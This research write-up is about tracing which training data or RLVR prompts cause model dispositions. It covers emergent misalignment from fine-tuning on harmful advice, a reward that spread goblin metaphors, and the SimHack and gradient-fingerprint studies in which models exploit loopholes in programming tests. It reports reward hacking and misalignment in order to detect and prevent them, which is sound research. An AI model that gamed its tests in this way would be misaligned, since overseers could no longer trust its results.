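A model may have learned a disposition from different data than the data that triggers it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterward, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that had become more active, such as one for an "uncensored" assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a model trained on good advice made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

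They then looked for the origin of these features in one million web documents, because the models' original training data is undisclosed. The documents that activated the features most often described villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model based on these documents produced misalignment at rates of up to 10.8%, but fine-tuning on versions that kept the human authors' content and tone did not reliably produce it. In Gemma 3 27B, the largest model, the rate reached 10.4% with these pairs, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents.

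Both the content and its presentation therefore seem to matter. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the match between features and documents is only a correlation, because they did not repeat the original training without those documents. They also found that the features that changed most during fine-tuning were not the ones that had the strongest effect when strengthened directly, which is another reason not to treat the size of a change as evidence of cause.

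### What carries over to RLVR

The distinction between concentrated and diffuse causes also applies to RLVR, and the abstention experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest examples of both. Their original reward rule created no incentive to abstain on any of the 40,000 problems, so removing a few hundred problems would change little. In another version, a tenth of the problems were unanswerable and rewarded abstaining. The incentive to abstain came from that tenth, so removing all of those problems should undo most of the change in abstention, although removing any one of them would not.

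The mechanism that Blank and colleagues found does not apply to RLVR, because an RLVR prompt contains no responses from other models. A similar effect could conceivably arise from the model's own rollouts. If correct solutions tend to sound slightly more confident than wrong ones on most prompts, each of those prompts would make the model a little more confident, and no small group of prompts would be responsible. Nobody has shown that this happens. In OLMo 3, sycophancy stayed about the same during the RLVR stage that followed DPO, so searching the RLVR prompts for its cause would have been pointless.

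Xiao and Aranguri's method would also need changes. A DPO dataset contains both responses, so one can compute their difference before training. For an RLVR prompt, one would have to sample rollouts and compare the correct ones with the wrong ones, and the result would change as the model changed. Xiao and Aranguri point out that nobody has tested their method on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

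Tracing can be easier when the cause is a reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentions. OpenAI compared rollouts for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the rollouts with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

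That reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when those instructions were absent. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. It does not report a comparison in which only the reward changed, so the evidence that the reward caused the rise is strong but circumstantial. The reward was for style, whereas RLVR rewards correctness, but the same comparison of rollouts would work just as well in RLVR and requires no gradients.

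### A proposed removal test

The proposed design below would test whether particular RLVR prompts cause a disposition. It adapts Xiao and Aranguri's removal experiment to training in which the model writes its own responses.

1. **Choose the disposition and its measure in advance.** For abstention, the measure could be how often the model says it does not know on unanswerable questions, together with how often it does so on answerable ones. The questions should come from several subjects and not appear in training.
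2. **Score every prompt for that disposition.** A simple score adds up the advantages of the rollouts that show the behaviour and divides by the size of the group.
3. **Create the training sets.** One set contains all the prompts, one lacks the top-scored prompts, and one lacks an equally large random group with similar topics and solve rates. A fourth set, without the prompts of highest reward variance, would serve the same purpose as Nautiyal's control for gradient size.
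4. **Retrain from the same starting model.** Each run should generate its own rollouts and last for the same number of steps. Every set should use the same list of seeds.
5. **Measure the disposition and accuracy separately.** Otherwise, a model that has merely learned less may look as if it had lost a particular tendency.

In the earlier rechecking example, the step 2 scores for the two groups are 2.89/8 = +0.36 and −1.73/8 = −0.22. The score is zero if every rollout shows the behaviour or none does, because the advantages add up to zero. The score uses the same kind of comparison as OpenAI's audit, but it ignores how training on one prompt affects behaviour on others. A gradient score could try to include that effect, but would need more computation.

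The possible results would have different explanations:

| Removing top-scored prompts | Removing random prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large change in the disposition | Little change | A concentrated cause that the score has found |
| Large change | Equally large change | The amount of training data matters, not these particular prompts |
| Little change | Little change | A diffuse cause, a poor score, or a disposition that was there before RLVR |

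The last result would need further experiments. Measuring the disposition in the starting model would show whether it came before RLVR. Planting a second behaviour with a known cause would show whether the score can detect a concentrated cause. If it can, the next step would be to change something that all the prompts share, such as the reward for abstaining.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the disposition varies between runs. The final strength of Nautiyal's planted habit had a standard deviation of 30 points across his three main runs. With that much variation, detecting a 30-point difference four times out of five would take about 16 seeds per training set, and a 15-point difference would take more than 60. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. Using the same seeds for every set might reduce the number needed. Sixteen seeds for each of the four sets would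 take 64 runs, fewer than the 156 in the main DataFlex-RL experiment.

### The closest existing experiments

No study published by early October 2026 appears to have carried out the whole test. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, come closest, because they identify individual prompts that spread a named behaviour during RLVR and then check their predictions with new training runs. The behaviour is reward hacking on programming problems, where the model exploits a loophole in the tests. SimHack is a simulator that predicts when at least half of the rollouts will do this. It works as follows:

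1. The starting model writes several rollouts for each prompt. SimHack records what share of them are correct, exploit the loophole or do neither.
2. For each simulated training step, it takes the prompts in the batch and draws outcomes at random according to these shares.
3. It adjusts the shares for all prompts, including those outside the batch. It has learned the size of these adjustments from a few real training runs.
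4. It repeats the simulation many times, which gives a range of possible dates for the spread of hacking.

The third step addresses how training on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on another, which variance and LIM scores leave out. SimHack used ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the typical onset of hacking in eight unseen training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 11%. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up had an error of 24%, because onset varied so much between runs.

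Deng, Bie and Ponomareva report that acting on the predictions helped in real training runs, where reordering the same problems let the model train 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, as did generating more rollouts per prompt. A prompt's contribution to hacking therefore depends on when the model encounters it, which a single value per prompt cannot capture.

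These experiments measure hacking during training on the programming problems themselves, which the faulty checker rewards directly, whereas the proposed test concerns a tendency that appears in other situations too. The 4-billion-parameter model is also the largest in the study.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) includes the random control but removes rollouts instead of prompts. Its method stops RLVR before hacking takes over, filters out rollouts that seem to exploit a loophole, and continues with supervised training on the rest. In one comparison, training on a random selection of rollouts lowered the score from 19.6% to 15.9%, so the extra training affected the score even without targeted filtering. The full test would extend SimHack's experiments by removing either its highest-risk prompts or a matched random group, then measuring the retrained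 models on tasks unrelated to programming.
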